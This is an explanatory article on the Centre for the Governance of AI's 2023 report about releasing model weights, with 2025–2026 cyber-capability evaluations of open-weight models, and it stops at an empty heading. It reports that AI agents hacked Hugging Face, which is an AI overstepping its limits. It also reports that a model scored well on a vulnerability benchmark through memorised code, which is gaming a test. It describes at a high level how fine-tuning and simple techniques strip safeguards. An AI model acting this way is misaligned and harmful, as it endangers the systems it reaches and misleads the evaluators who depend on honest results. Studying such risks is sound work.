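# "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models": the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2023 report and the dispute over releasing model weights

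## What the report argues and what it means by open-sourcing

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as GPT-4, which powered OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run and change the model without the developer's help or permission. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in queries. Others post them online for anyone to download. In 2023 people in the field often called this "open-sourcing", but "open-weight" release is now the more common term.

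In September 2023, a group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The report argued that some models likely to arrive in the near future might be too dangerous to release for download, at least at first. It also argued that developers could pursue many of the goals of openness in other ways.

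The report dates from 29 September 2023 and has 22 authors. Twelve, including the lead author Elizabeth Seger, list GovAI as an affiliation. The others come from universities (including Cambridge, Harvard and Montreal), the AI institute Mila, and policy groups such as the Legal Priorities Project and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. According to a note on the front page, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" by either the individual or their employer. The people thanked for comments include some from the open-source side, such as Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a collective that publishes its models in full.

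### The setting in 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence meant to prevent misuse. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a download link to the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly over file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", because the general public still had little access while any malicious actor who looked for the model could find it.

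Three months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained about the leak in a US Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They granted that full access to a model allows research that closed systems do not, and that open models could help keep a few corporations from dominating the field. But they thought developers could update and police centralised models more easily, and they found little sign that Meta had assessed the risks beforehand. They also asked whether Meta had any policy on when a model should not be available to the public. The GovAI report in effect tries to set out what such a policy should contain.

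OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-4 only through its own interfaces. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Seger and colleagues concede that for-profit companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. Then on 18 July Meta (2023) released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, and called it "open source".

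### What a developer publishes

The architecture is the code that specifies what kinds of layers a model has, how they connect, and what the model takes as input and produces as output. The weights are the values that training produces for that architecture. Inference code runs the finished model on a user's input. Training code defines the architecture and contains the procedure that adjusts the weights over many passes through the data.

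In an appendix, Seger and colleagues explain what each component lets an outsider do. The weights alone are useless, and the architecture alone mostly helps a reader understand how to train a similar model. Anyone who has both can run the model with very little computing power, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behavior. If the inference code is missing, a programmer can easily write a substitute or ask a chatbot for one.

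Training code is much less useful to most people without the weights, because they would need the data and would have to pay for the training run again. For the leading models of 2023, that run cost $10–100 million in computing. Even for the largest Llama 2 model, "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" estimates a training cost of $1.7–3.4 million, compared with about $4 an hour to rent the chips to run it. The dispute centres on weights rather than code because of this gap.

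It is also one reason why the term "open source" transfers badly from software. Programmers can normally rebuild a program from its source code. For an AI model, "source code" could mean the training code, the inference code or both, and neither includes the trained model. Klyman's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* describes a different limit to the analogy, raised by Peter Cihon of the software platform GitHub, who also commented on the GovAI paper. Cihon argued that the vast capabilities of foundation models place a greater responsibility on their developers.

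Licences are a further difficulty. Since 1998, "open source" software has had a formal definition with ten criteria for licences, two of which forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* discriminates in both ways. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this seemed to shut out a few of Meta's social media competitors. (Seger and colleagues slightly overstate the restriction when they write that such companies cannot use the model commercially.) The agreement also bars all licensees from using the model's outputs to improve a rival language model, and an acceptable use policy rules out whole areas of activity.

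The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected at once. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomes the wider access but accuses Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It also objects that the use policy's ban on uses in critical infrastructure or with controlled substances excludes beneficial work as well as harmful work. Meta did not change its position, and the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeats the charge against the Llama 3 licences.

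Seger and colleagues call a model "open-source" if at least its architecture and trained weights are publicly available at no cost, whatever its licensing terms. They accept that Llama 2 is not open source in the strict sense. But a developer can hardly track what people do with a model they have downloaded, and licensing terms will not deter someone planning serious harm. The definition seems right for a paper about risk, although it blurs a licensing distinction that matters a good deal to companies wanting to build on these models.

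### From fully closed to fully open

There are several options between secrecy and full publication. The report takes its classification of them from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
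| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Simple use through a website or app on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries through a programming interface (API), sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model itself, with some components held back | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

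Three terms from this literature recur throughout the dispute:

- Structured access means letting people use or study a model through a channel that the developer controls and can close, such as an API.
- Gated download means giving the weights only to vetted recipients.
- Staged release means widening access step by step and watching for harm before each step.

The first LLaMA was a gated download, and its weights leaked weeks after Solaiman warned that gating is unreliable for downloadable systems because recipients can pass the weights on. A staged release had already failed in a similar way in 2022, when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered access on its own servers. Seger and colleagues expect such leaks to be frequent, since the files are small enough to share easily and without trace.

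The report's definition of open-source covers the bottom row of the table and the ungated part of the row above it. That boundary matters more than the others on the gradient because it marks a sharp drop in the developer's control. A developer who offers a model through an API can later tighten the rules or switch it off, but can do neither once the model has been openly downloaded.

The map shows what a developer makes available, which can differ from what people can use. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) points out that an open-weight model may be useless to someone without the hardware or a workable interface, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach a mass public, including bad actors. The GovAI definition leaves this out, so two models can both count as open-source even if one runs on a laptop and the other needs a data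 centre.

### "Highly capable", "extreme risk" and the missing word "frontier"

The report covers highly capable foundation models rather than all downloadable models. Seger and colleagues define a highly capable model as one that does well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, in many cases matching or beating a human. They give no benchmark or score, so the definition alone isn't enough to tell whether a given model qualifies.

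The report defines extreme risk as the risk of "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions". A footnote, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, indicates the scale, for instance tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. The authors have in mind capabilities such as helping non-experts obtain biological weapons and giving attackers new ways to cripple computer systems. A model could meet the report's definition of highly capable without posing extreme risk, which is why the conclusion concerns only "some" highly capable models.

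Much of the policy writing of 2023 used "frontier" to mean the most advanced models at any given time. The report deliberately avoids the word, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out, yet a rule limited to frontier models would no longer cover it. The report also leaves out narrow, specialised models, but it does not assume they are safe, and it cites work showing that ordinary drug-discovery tools can help design chemical weapons.

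### The argument

With the terms in place, the case comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future could enable extreme harm.
2. Publishing the weights of such models would help attackers more than defenders, and nobody can undo it.
3. Other methods can secure much of the benefit of openness at less risk.

So developers should not open-source such models, at least initially.

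Seger and colleagues hedge each step. They think the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They call the claim about attackers and defenders tentative, because the balance will vary from model to model, and they admit that the alternatives have shortcomings. The conclusion also holds for a particular model only if the added risk exceeds the benefits that the alternatives fail to capture. None of the premises establishes this, and the authors leave the comparison to case-by-case risk assessment.

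Publication is irreversible, which helps explain the words "at least initially". If the risk is uncertain, a developer has reason to wait, because it can still publish a model a year later if the model turns out to be safe, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. However, waiting delays the benefits and may let competitors take the market, and a leak can make the model public at any time.

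The report makes five recommendations. Developers and governments should accept that certain highly capable models will be too dangerous to open-source at first. Developers should decide whether to open-source a model only after a rigorous risk assessment, which must consider what others could turn the model into by fine-tuning. They should consider alternatives, such as staged release, access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of decisions about AI. They should also work with standards bodies and open-source communities to set fine-grained standards for releasing each model component. Finally, governments should oversee open-source models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough. The report lists liability law, licensing requirements and fines as ways to do this, but doesn't recommend a particular combination.

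Seger and colleagues write that open-sourcing has so far brought substantial net benefits and "remains a valuable practice in most cases". They do not claim that any existing model was already too risky to publish. They summarize their position as "make open-source decisions with care".

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" is less clear about the next generation of models. Section 2.1 says it is "prudent to assume" that these models could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real, and it urges developers and policymakers to act now. It relies partly on a statement by the AI company Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude with biosecurity experts. Anthropic judged the help such models could give to misuse of biology "likely small today" but thought serious effects possible within two to three years. Yet footnote 30, attached to the first recommendation, disclaims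 any prediction about how dangerous the next generation will be.

The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, since developers can prepare for a dangerous model without predicting one. But they imply different defaults. If developers should assume danger, they have to show that a new model is safe before publishing its weights, whereas if the report makes no prediction, publication remains the normal course until an assessment finds a serious threat. The first recommendation follows the second reading, since it suggests withholding the weights by default only once developers "find that a model poses significant threats" and that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Section 2.1 is then best read as a reason to have the assessments ready in time. On that reading, a harmless next generation of models would not refute the report, but the first premise becomes a claim about what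 could happen, with no date by which anyone could check it.

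## Whether publishing weights helps attackers more than defenders

### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can limit misuse by screening requests and answers with separate software, watching for suspicious accounts and closing them, and training the model to refuse certain requests. A downloaded copy has no such screening or monitoring unless the person running it adds them. The trained refusals come with the weights, but developers create them by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can remove them.

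Seger and colleagues thought a graduate-level course in machine learning would teach someone enough to fine-tune a model. Giving a model a new dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data as well as skill and computing power. They knew of no reliable way to stop people from bypassing a published model's safeguards. This had hardly changed by July 2026, when the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that trained refusals were often easy to reverse.

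The developer also cannot take the model back. It can ask websites to stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Both sides of the dispute accept this. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) doubt much of the evidence against open weights, but they too call release irreversible.

Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. In 2023 researchers used the weights of open models to develop attacks that got past their refusals, and the same attacks worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues count this as a risk of openness, while Kapoor and colleagues list the experiment among the research that open weights made possible. Both are right, since the companies behind the closed models also learned of the weakness.

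Publication also spares an attacker the cost of training. For the largest Llama 2 model, the report's estimate of $1.7–3.4 million rests on the 1,720,320 chip-hours that Meta reported, at 2023 prices of $1 to $2 each. The $4 an hour for running the model is the rent of two such chips. So the training bill would have bought roughly 430,000 to 860,000 hours of use, or 49 to 98 years without a break. (The lower figure assumes that Meta paid half the price an ordinary customer did. At equal prices the answer is always about 860,000.)

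Heavy use still adds up, but Seger and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only one critical vulnerability.

### Why flaws stay in circulation

Most people who download a model do not want to harm anyone. They build products on it, adapt it to new tasks or connect it to other tools, and its flaws end up in those products. The developer may later find a flaw and publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

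Ordinary software has this problem too, because many users never install updates. But a software update usually benefits the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone using an image generator to make nude art. If the new version blocks such images, that person has a reason to keep the old one, and perhaps to keep quiet about its other flaws. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has an even stronger reason.

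### Five factors in the balance

Publication helps both attackers and defenders, so none of this yet shows that attackers gain more. To compare the gains, the report uses a framework from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. They named five factors that determine which side a publication helps more.

| Factor | A bug in ordinary software | A flaw in an AI model |
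|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: would people have the knowledge anyway? | Probably, because bugs are easy to find | Much less so, because the weights reveal a great deal |
| Absorption and application: can people use what they learn? | Depends on how much the notice discloses and who reads it | The model is ready to run, and altering it takes moderate skill |
| Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will help? | Many outside programmers can | Outsiders can help, but the research is slow and expensive |
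| Availability of solutions: does a good fix exist? | Usually, and it often removes the bug completely | Fixes tend to be partial |
| Propagation: how hard is it to spread the fix? | Easy, through automatic updates | Hard, because nobody controls the copies |

The report makes no direct comparison on absorption, so the entries in that row draw on its remarks about how easily people can run and modify a model. It gives most attention to the lack of good fixes. Researchers understand too little about how large models work internally to trace every failure to its source. A model's answers also vary between runs, which makes it hard to rule out a bad one.

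The table's software column is too optimistic, which makes the real contrast with AI look larger than it is. Seger and colleagues say there that automatic updates spread patches easily, but a page later they cite evidence that people who build on open-source software usually fail to install patches.

A bigger problem is that the comparison does not distinguish attacks on a model from attacks that use one. The right-hand column fits a trick that makes a chatbot give harmful answers, which is fixed by repairing the chatbot. But if a criminal uses an open-weight model to find a hole in a hospital's software, the hospital needs an ordinary software patch, and its own staff could have used the same model to find the hole first. If someone uses a model to help create a new pathogen, there is no comparable patch. The balance may therefore depend more on what someone does with the model than on whether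 what is published is software or AI.

The report's tentative verdict leaves room for this, since it accepts that the balance also depends on the use and the components released, and that defenses may improve. The report states with more confidence only that publishing AI favors offense more than publishing software does. This claim is weaker than the second premise, because publishing AI could be worse than publishing software in this respect and still help defenders on the whole.

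### The objection from marginal risk

Malware and propaganda existed long before language models. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk an open-weight model adds to what closed models and existing tools such as web search already allow. Their 25 authors include Stella Biderman and Peter Cihon, who commented on the GovAI report. They set out six steps for showing marginal risk and applied them to seven earlier studies, using the GovAI report as their example on cybersecurity.

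| Step | Mark for the GovAI report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | At most partial | Describes malware only broadly and names no clear attacker |
| Describe the existing risk | Absent | No account of how common or harmful malware attacks already are |
| Describe existing defenses | At most partial | Mentions some, such as rewards for reporting bugs, without assessing them |
| Give evidence of marginal risk | Absent | No comparison with web search or closed models |
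| Assess how easily defenders can respond | At most partial | Does not consider language models as defensive tools |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Absent | Calls the balance tentative, but does not analyze it for cybersecurity |

Six of the seven studies had gaps, so the report was not unusual in having them. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an analysis with gaps can still be correct, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk to society.

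In their own analysis of one cyber threat, the automated search for software vulnerabilities, they rated the marginal risk of open models at that time as low. They knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded in using an open model for this. When they gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of vulnerable code, both found the flaw, so an attacker gained little from having the weights. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But the low rating depends on defenders keeping their lead in tools and on the balance not changing dramatically as models improve.

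Seger and colleagues have a partial answer, because they wrote about future models and nobody could have collected evidence of harm from models that did not exist. That excuses the missing evidence of marginal risk, but in 2023 they could still have described the existing level of cybercrime and stated the resources they assumed attackers would have.

Scoring cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps cannot capture dangers nobody has thought of yet, and that anyone deciding whether to release a model must also weigh the benefits.

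### What the tests of 2026 measured

By 2026 some open-weight models were strong enough to test the prediction. AISI measured how far they trailed closed models by finding the closed model with the nearest score and comparing release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, which had four levels of difficulty, from tasks a technically minded beginner could do to tasks that require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier.

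AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test the models on. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so they were easier targets than a well-guarded company.

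At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for the closed models in AISI's comparison.

The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders will have the better tools, but the advantage lasts only a few months and has been shrinking.

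The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate for the same model using a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives the model a known flaw in Chrome's engine for running web code and measures how powerful an exploit (a working attack on the flaw) the model can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

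CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these capability tests, so the scores compare what the models can do. An ordinary customer of a closed model may get much less help. In separate tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on misuse, since someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

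Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was stronger but still well short of the leading models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. In 41 tasks it never achieved a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the top closed models achieved about 20. On the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. That is a serious ability, but the damage it could do is far below what the report means by extreme risk.

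The gap narrowed again a few weeks later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and released the weights after two weeks of safety tests with security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest Llama 2, so the $4 an hour that was enough in 2023 no longer buys sufficient hardware for a leading open-weight model.

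Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to selected defenders because of its skill at building exploits. In September, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, it produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, within about five months an open-weight model had nearly matched a closed one that its developer thought too dangerous for general release.

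Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Kapoor and colleagues had found that the GovAI report lacked this kind of comparison between open and closed models. The result favors the report's side, although Anthropic sells a rival product and chose the tests. Stricter refusals would have made only a limited difference, because they would slow down an unskilled user but not someone able to retrain the model.

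Other results for GLM-5.3 are better news for defenders, who mostly need to find and confirm security flaws, while attackers also need to turn them into working attacks. According to figures that Z.ai gave the press, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 slightly beat the newer Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but trailed it at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

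However, the high score for finding flaws may overstate the model's ability. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and reviewed the runs in which GLM-5.3 found them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of those successes. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Such memory does not help with private software the model has never seen. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

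Highly capable models can also help defenders find vulnerabilities. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a public register that Z.ai opened when it announced the model, listing 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. But Z.ai had found these before it published the weights, and Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 with a model that never became public. Neither case shows how much publishing the weights helps defenders.

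The evidence on biology is much more limited, although biological weapons are among the report's gravest concerns. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested. Its benchmark did not check whether the answers were accurate, so it measured willingness to help rather than ability. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies used much weaker models, and the cyber results don't show how much current models would help with such an attack, because a model may improve at one kind of task faster than at another.

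### What harm people have recorded

All of these tests measured what a model can do under controlled conditions. The clearest case of actual harm that Kapoor and colleagues found involved image generators rather than language models. By early 2024 people had used open-weight generators to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Fine-tuning let users target a particular person, and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and saw few plausible defenses. The victims suffer real harm, but it is outside the report's definition of extreme risk.

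There is much less evidence about cyberattacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time for investigators to detect an attack and trace it to a particular tool. When criminals use a hosted model, its developer can search the logs for their activity. Nobody keeps such logs for a copy on a private machine, so some attacks that use GLM-5.3 may never be attributed to it.

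## Whether the benefits of openness can be had without publishing weights

Withholding a dangerous model's weights also prevents people from using them for good. The report's third premise is that developers can secure much of that good in other ways. Seger and colleagues consider three benefits: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. For each, they ask how much publishing the weights of highly capable models would add, and what could be done instead.

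### Outside evaluation

People outside a company find faults that its staff miss, and they have less reason to keep quiet about them. Whether they need the weights depends on the fault. Outsiders can often find a discrete bug, such as a glitch in the interface or a leak of users' data, just by using the product. The company can usually fix such a bug easily, so a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw) provides much of the benefit of openness. But people who have the full materials can find more bugs, repair their own copies, and send the repairs to the developer.

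Complex safety problems are harder to find. A large model may have abilities that nobody discovers until months after release, when someone tries a clever prompt or connects it to other software. Some abilities appear only after fine-tuning, so testers need to alter the model as well as prompt it. Published weights allow this, and according to the report, openness is most useful for problems of this kind.

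Most of the report's alternatives to publishing weights give selected people more access to a model than ordinary customers get. In an audit, a developer lets an outside organization test the model. Before releasing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center test it for dangerous capabilities. Auditors can do much of this work by sending prompts and reading the answers. For tests that involve fine-tuning, the developer can let vetted researchers download the weights, though the weights might then leak. It can also offer them a research API, which lets them alter the model more freely than a commercial API does.

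A safety bounty lets anyone test a model and pays those who find new ways around its safeguards, or abilities that the developer's own tests missed. OpenAI tried one with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 in API credits, and received more than 1,500 submissions despite little publicity. The company learned which attacks were most common, but the entries revealed little else that its own testers didn't already know. Those testers may have been thorough, or people who can only type prompts may tend to find the same things. Seger later said in a Carnegie Council podcast interview that bounties still fall short of an open-source project, where people can contribute directly.

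Seger and colleagues argue that a developer that controls access to its model can choose a friendly auditor, who is less likely to expose embarrassing failures. They therefore suggest that governments consider mandatory audits for large and potentially dangerous models, with the findings going to the public or a regulator.

The report calls the other problem "independence by permissions". Academics may do careful, honest research on a closed model, but they can study only the questions that the developer's permissions allow. With a new model, they may not know what access to ask for, and the developer has little incentive to tell them what it suspects about the model. The report proposes that an independent body allocate access instead, and mentions the British government's new Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate.

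Critics doubt that such access can be as useful as having the weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US civil liberties group, argued for open models in its response to a government consultation. It argues that testers who see only a model's answers mostly find the harms they think to look for, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result.

Its example is research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues on prejudice against dialects. They found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for a defendant whose statement was in African American English than for one whose statement was in standard American English. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because it was closed. A research interface with deeper access might have allowed the remaining tests, so the example is stronger evidence against the access companies offered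 at the time than against structured access in general.

That answer is harder to apply to a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Hugging Face had to analyze the attack with an open model because its questions set off the security filters of closed ones. A developer could exempt known defenders from such filters, but it would have to do so before an attack.

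Even access to the weights doesn't allow every kind of scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models commonly withhold. Seger said in the interview that people can do most of the harm with the weights, while many of the benefits also require training code and records of how the developer built the model. If so, a developer could publish much of that other material while withholding the weights, though OpenAI withheld both for GPT-4.

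### Three kinds of progress

The report divides progress in AI into integration (finding new uses for a model and building it into other products), safety research, and capability (making the most advanced models more powerful). According to the report, openness is likely to help integration most. Someone who adapts a finished model needs an idea and some skill, but not the money to train a model from scratch.

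Fine-tuning an existing model can be cheap. The Center for Democracy & Technology lists three early chatbots, Vicuna, Alpaca and Koala, that researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA for about $100 to $600 each. In preliminary tests, they performed nearly as well as OpenAI's chatbots of the time. Other developers used Llama 2 to build models for Southeast Asian languages that the main commercial models handled poorly.

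Seger and colleagues suggest plugins as a substitute for publishing weights. Plugins connect a hosted model to other services, and the developer or an independent auditor would review them before publication. A business that needs to test a model more thoroughly could get a gated download. The developer would first check who the business was and what it planned to do, and would mark each copy with a unique fingerprint where feasible.

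Building on a closed model is a poor replacement for having the weights. Businesses told the Center for Democracy & Technology that closed models and their terms of service change so often that it is hard to keep a product stable or honor contracts with clients. A company that has fine-tuned a model through one provider's API cannot move the result to another provider. A developer that reviews plugins itself can also block products that might compete with its own.

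However, when a dangerous model is withheld, users lose only its advantage over the best model that is safe to publish. Many uses do not need the most capable model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), a report on how countries other than the United States and China can benefit from AI, says that small, specialized models are becoming central to many valuable tasks. It expects most of AI's economic value to come from adapting and using models, which suggests that a narrow exception for dangerous models would leave most of that work unaffected. The loss would grow if the threshold for "dangerous" came to cover the models that ordinary businesses rely on.

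The access that safety researchers need depends on what they study. Those who measure what a model can do often need only its answers. Those who study how to make a model follow human preferences usually have to fine-tune it, and with commercial APIs they often can't tell exactly what model they are working with. In one example from the report, researchers who wanted to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions left out a comparison between two families of OpenAI models because they could not tell whether both started from the same base model.

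Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, needs full or nearly full access. The 2023 report said that opening the largest models would not yet help this field much, because its methods were too immature to be "computationally doable" on them. That assessment was soon out of date. Anthropic has since applied such methods to its commercial models, including Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Neither was the largest in its family, but access had become a barrier for models of that size, since outsiders could not repeat the work without the weights, which Anthropic had not published.

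Outsiders can now study open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, so publication has given them much of what they lacked. They still have to pay for computing power and energy, which is why *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls open models "impure public goods". Seger and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that safety researchers outside the big companies sometimes lacked the computers to run highly capable models.

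The research APIs that the report recommends would have to stay available as well as give enough access. GitHub (2024), the code-sharing platform, told the same US consultation that other researchers can reproduce a result only if they still have access to the model. Companies regularly retire closed models, but a downloaded copy remains usable. A developer could match that only by promising to keep old versions running for researchers.

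The report also proposes ways to speed up safety research that don't depend on access to models, such as prizes of millions or even billions of dollars for major breakthroughs, or agreements by companies to spend a fixed share of their profits on safety research. In the Carnegie Council interview, Seger gave funding priority over open weights. She contrasted the $10 billion that a company might soon spend on training one model with the roughly $100 million that Britain had given its AI Safety Institute. But more funding would not give outsiders access to a closed model, so it complements open weights rather than replacing them.

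The report predicted that advances in frontier capability would come "nearly exclusively" from leading labs in leading nations, because few others could afford the computing power, data and staff. It cited a projection that training a new model would soon cost $1–10 billion. The prediction has held up well. The Tony Blair Institute still expects a small number of American and Chinese firms to develop the largest frontier models, and in October 2026 the top eight language models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, according to Newsroom America.

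Open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, but mostly because companies published the weights of their own models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main releases by date. Those from 2023 came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and all four from 2026 came from Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Volunteers can improve these models even if they lack the means to train the next generation.

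Open research has still contributed a great deal to frontier AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that the 2017 paper behind today's language models came with open code and data, and that closed models build on it. But faster progress in AI capabilities is a benefit only if it does more good than harm, and Seger and colleagues do not assume that it does.

### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

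Supporters often say that open models "democratize" AI. Seger told the Carnegie Council that she had grown frustrated with people using the word for "all things good" and so wrote a paper separating four meanings. The GovAI report uses these meanings to examine what publishing weights would spread more widely.

| What spreads | What open weights add | What limits the effect | What else could help |
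|---|---|---|---|
| Development | More people can study and change models | Leading-edge work needs money, chips, data and staff | Training, technical support and cloud computing |
| Use | Developers can adapt models to more needs | Most people also need a simple interface | Controlled use of a risky system, with wide access to its products |
| Profits | Users pay the developer less, and rivals can compete | Large companies can absorb outsiders' improvements | Taxes, profit-sharing pledges and payment for training data |
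| Governance | More developers can influence the technology | The wider public gains little say over decisions | Public deliberation, elected boards and regulation |

The entry on use is based on the idea that people can benefit from a system without using it themselves. The report gives the hypothetical example of a drug-discovery model that could also design poisons. A trusted operator could run the model in a controlled setting, and everyone could still have the medicines.

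Seger and colleagues expect openness to help least with governance. Most people will never fine-tune a model, and being able to download one for free gives them no say in which models companies build or release. A company that publishes weights makes one of those decisions for everyone and cannot reverse it. Seger considers governance the most important of the four meanings, partly because the others can conflict with it. For example, a company might let more people develop AI by releasing a model that the public would have preferred it to withhold.

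The report therefore proposes that people affected by AI take part directly in the decisions. A company or government could convene a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population, and ask it when a model should be open. The public could help select a company's oversight board. A trust run by a representative committee could hold a "golden share" in the company, which outvotes all other shares. Governments could require companies to get authorization before releasing a large foundation model. They would first consult developers, open-source communities, academics and civil society so that the industry does not write its own rules.

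These measures would address public control more directly than publishing weights does, but in 2023 they were mostly ideas and pilots. Meta had run public deliberations on some of its policies, and OpenAI had just launched a grant program for experiments with democratic input. The report criticizes openness for what it fails to achieve in practice, then compares it with institutions that mostly did not yet exist. Until they do, a developer that withholds its weights keeps the power to make decisions about its model.

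### Access by permission

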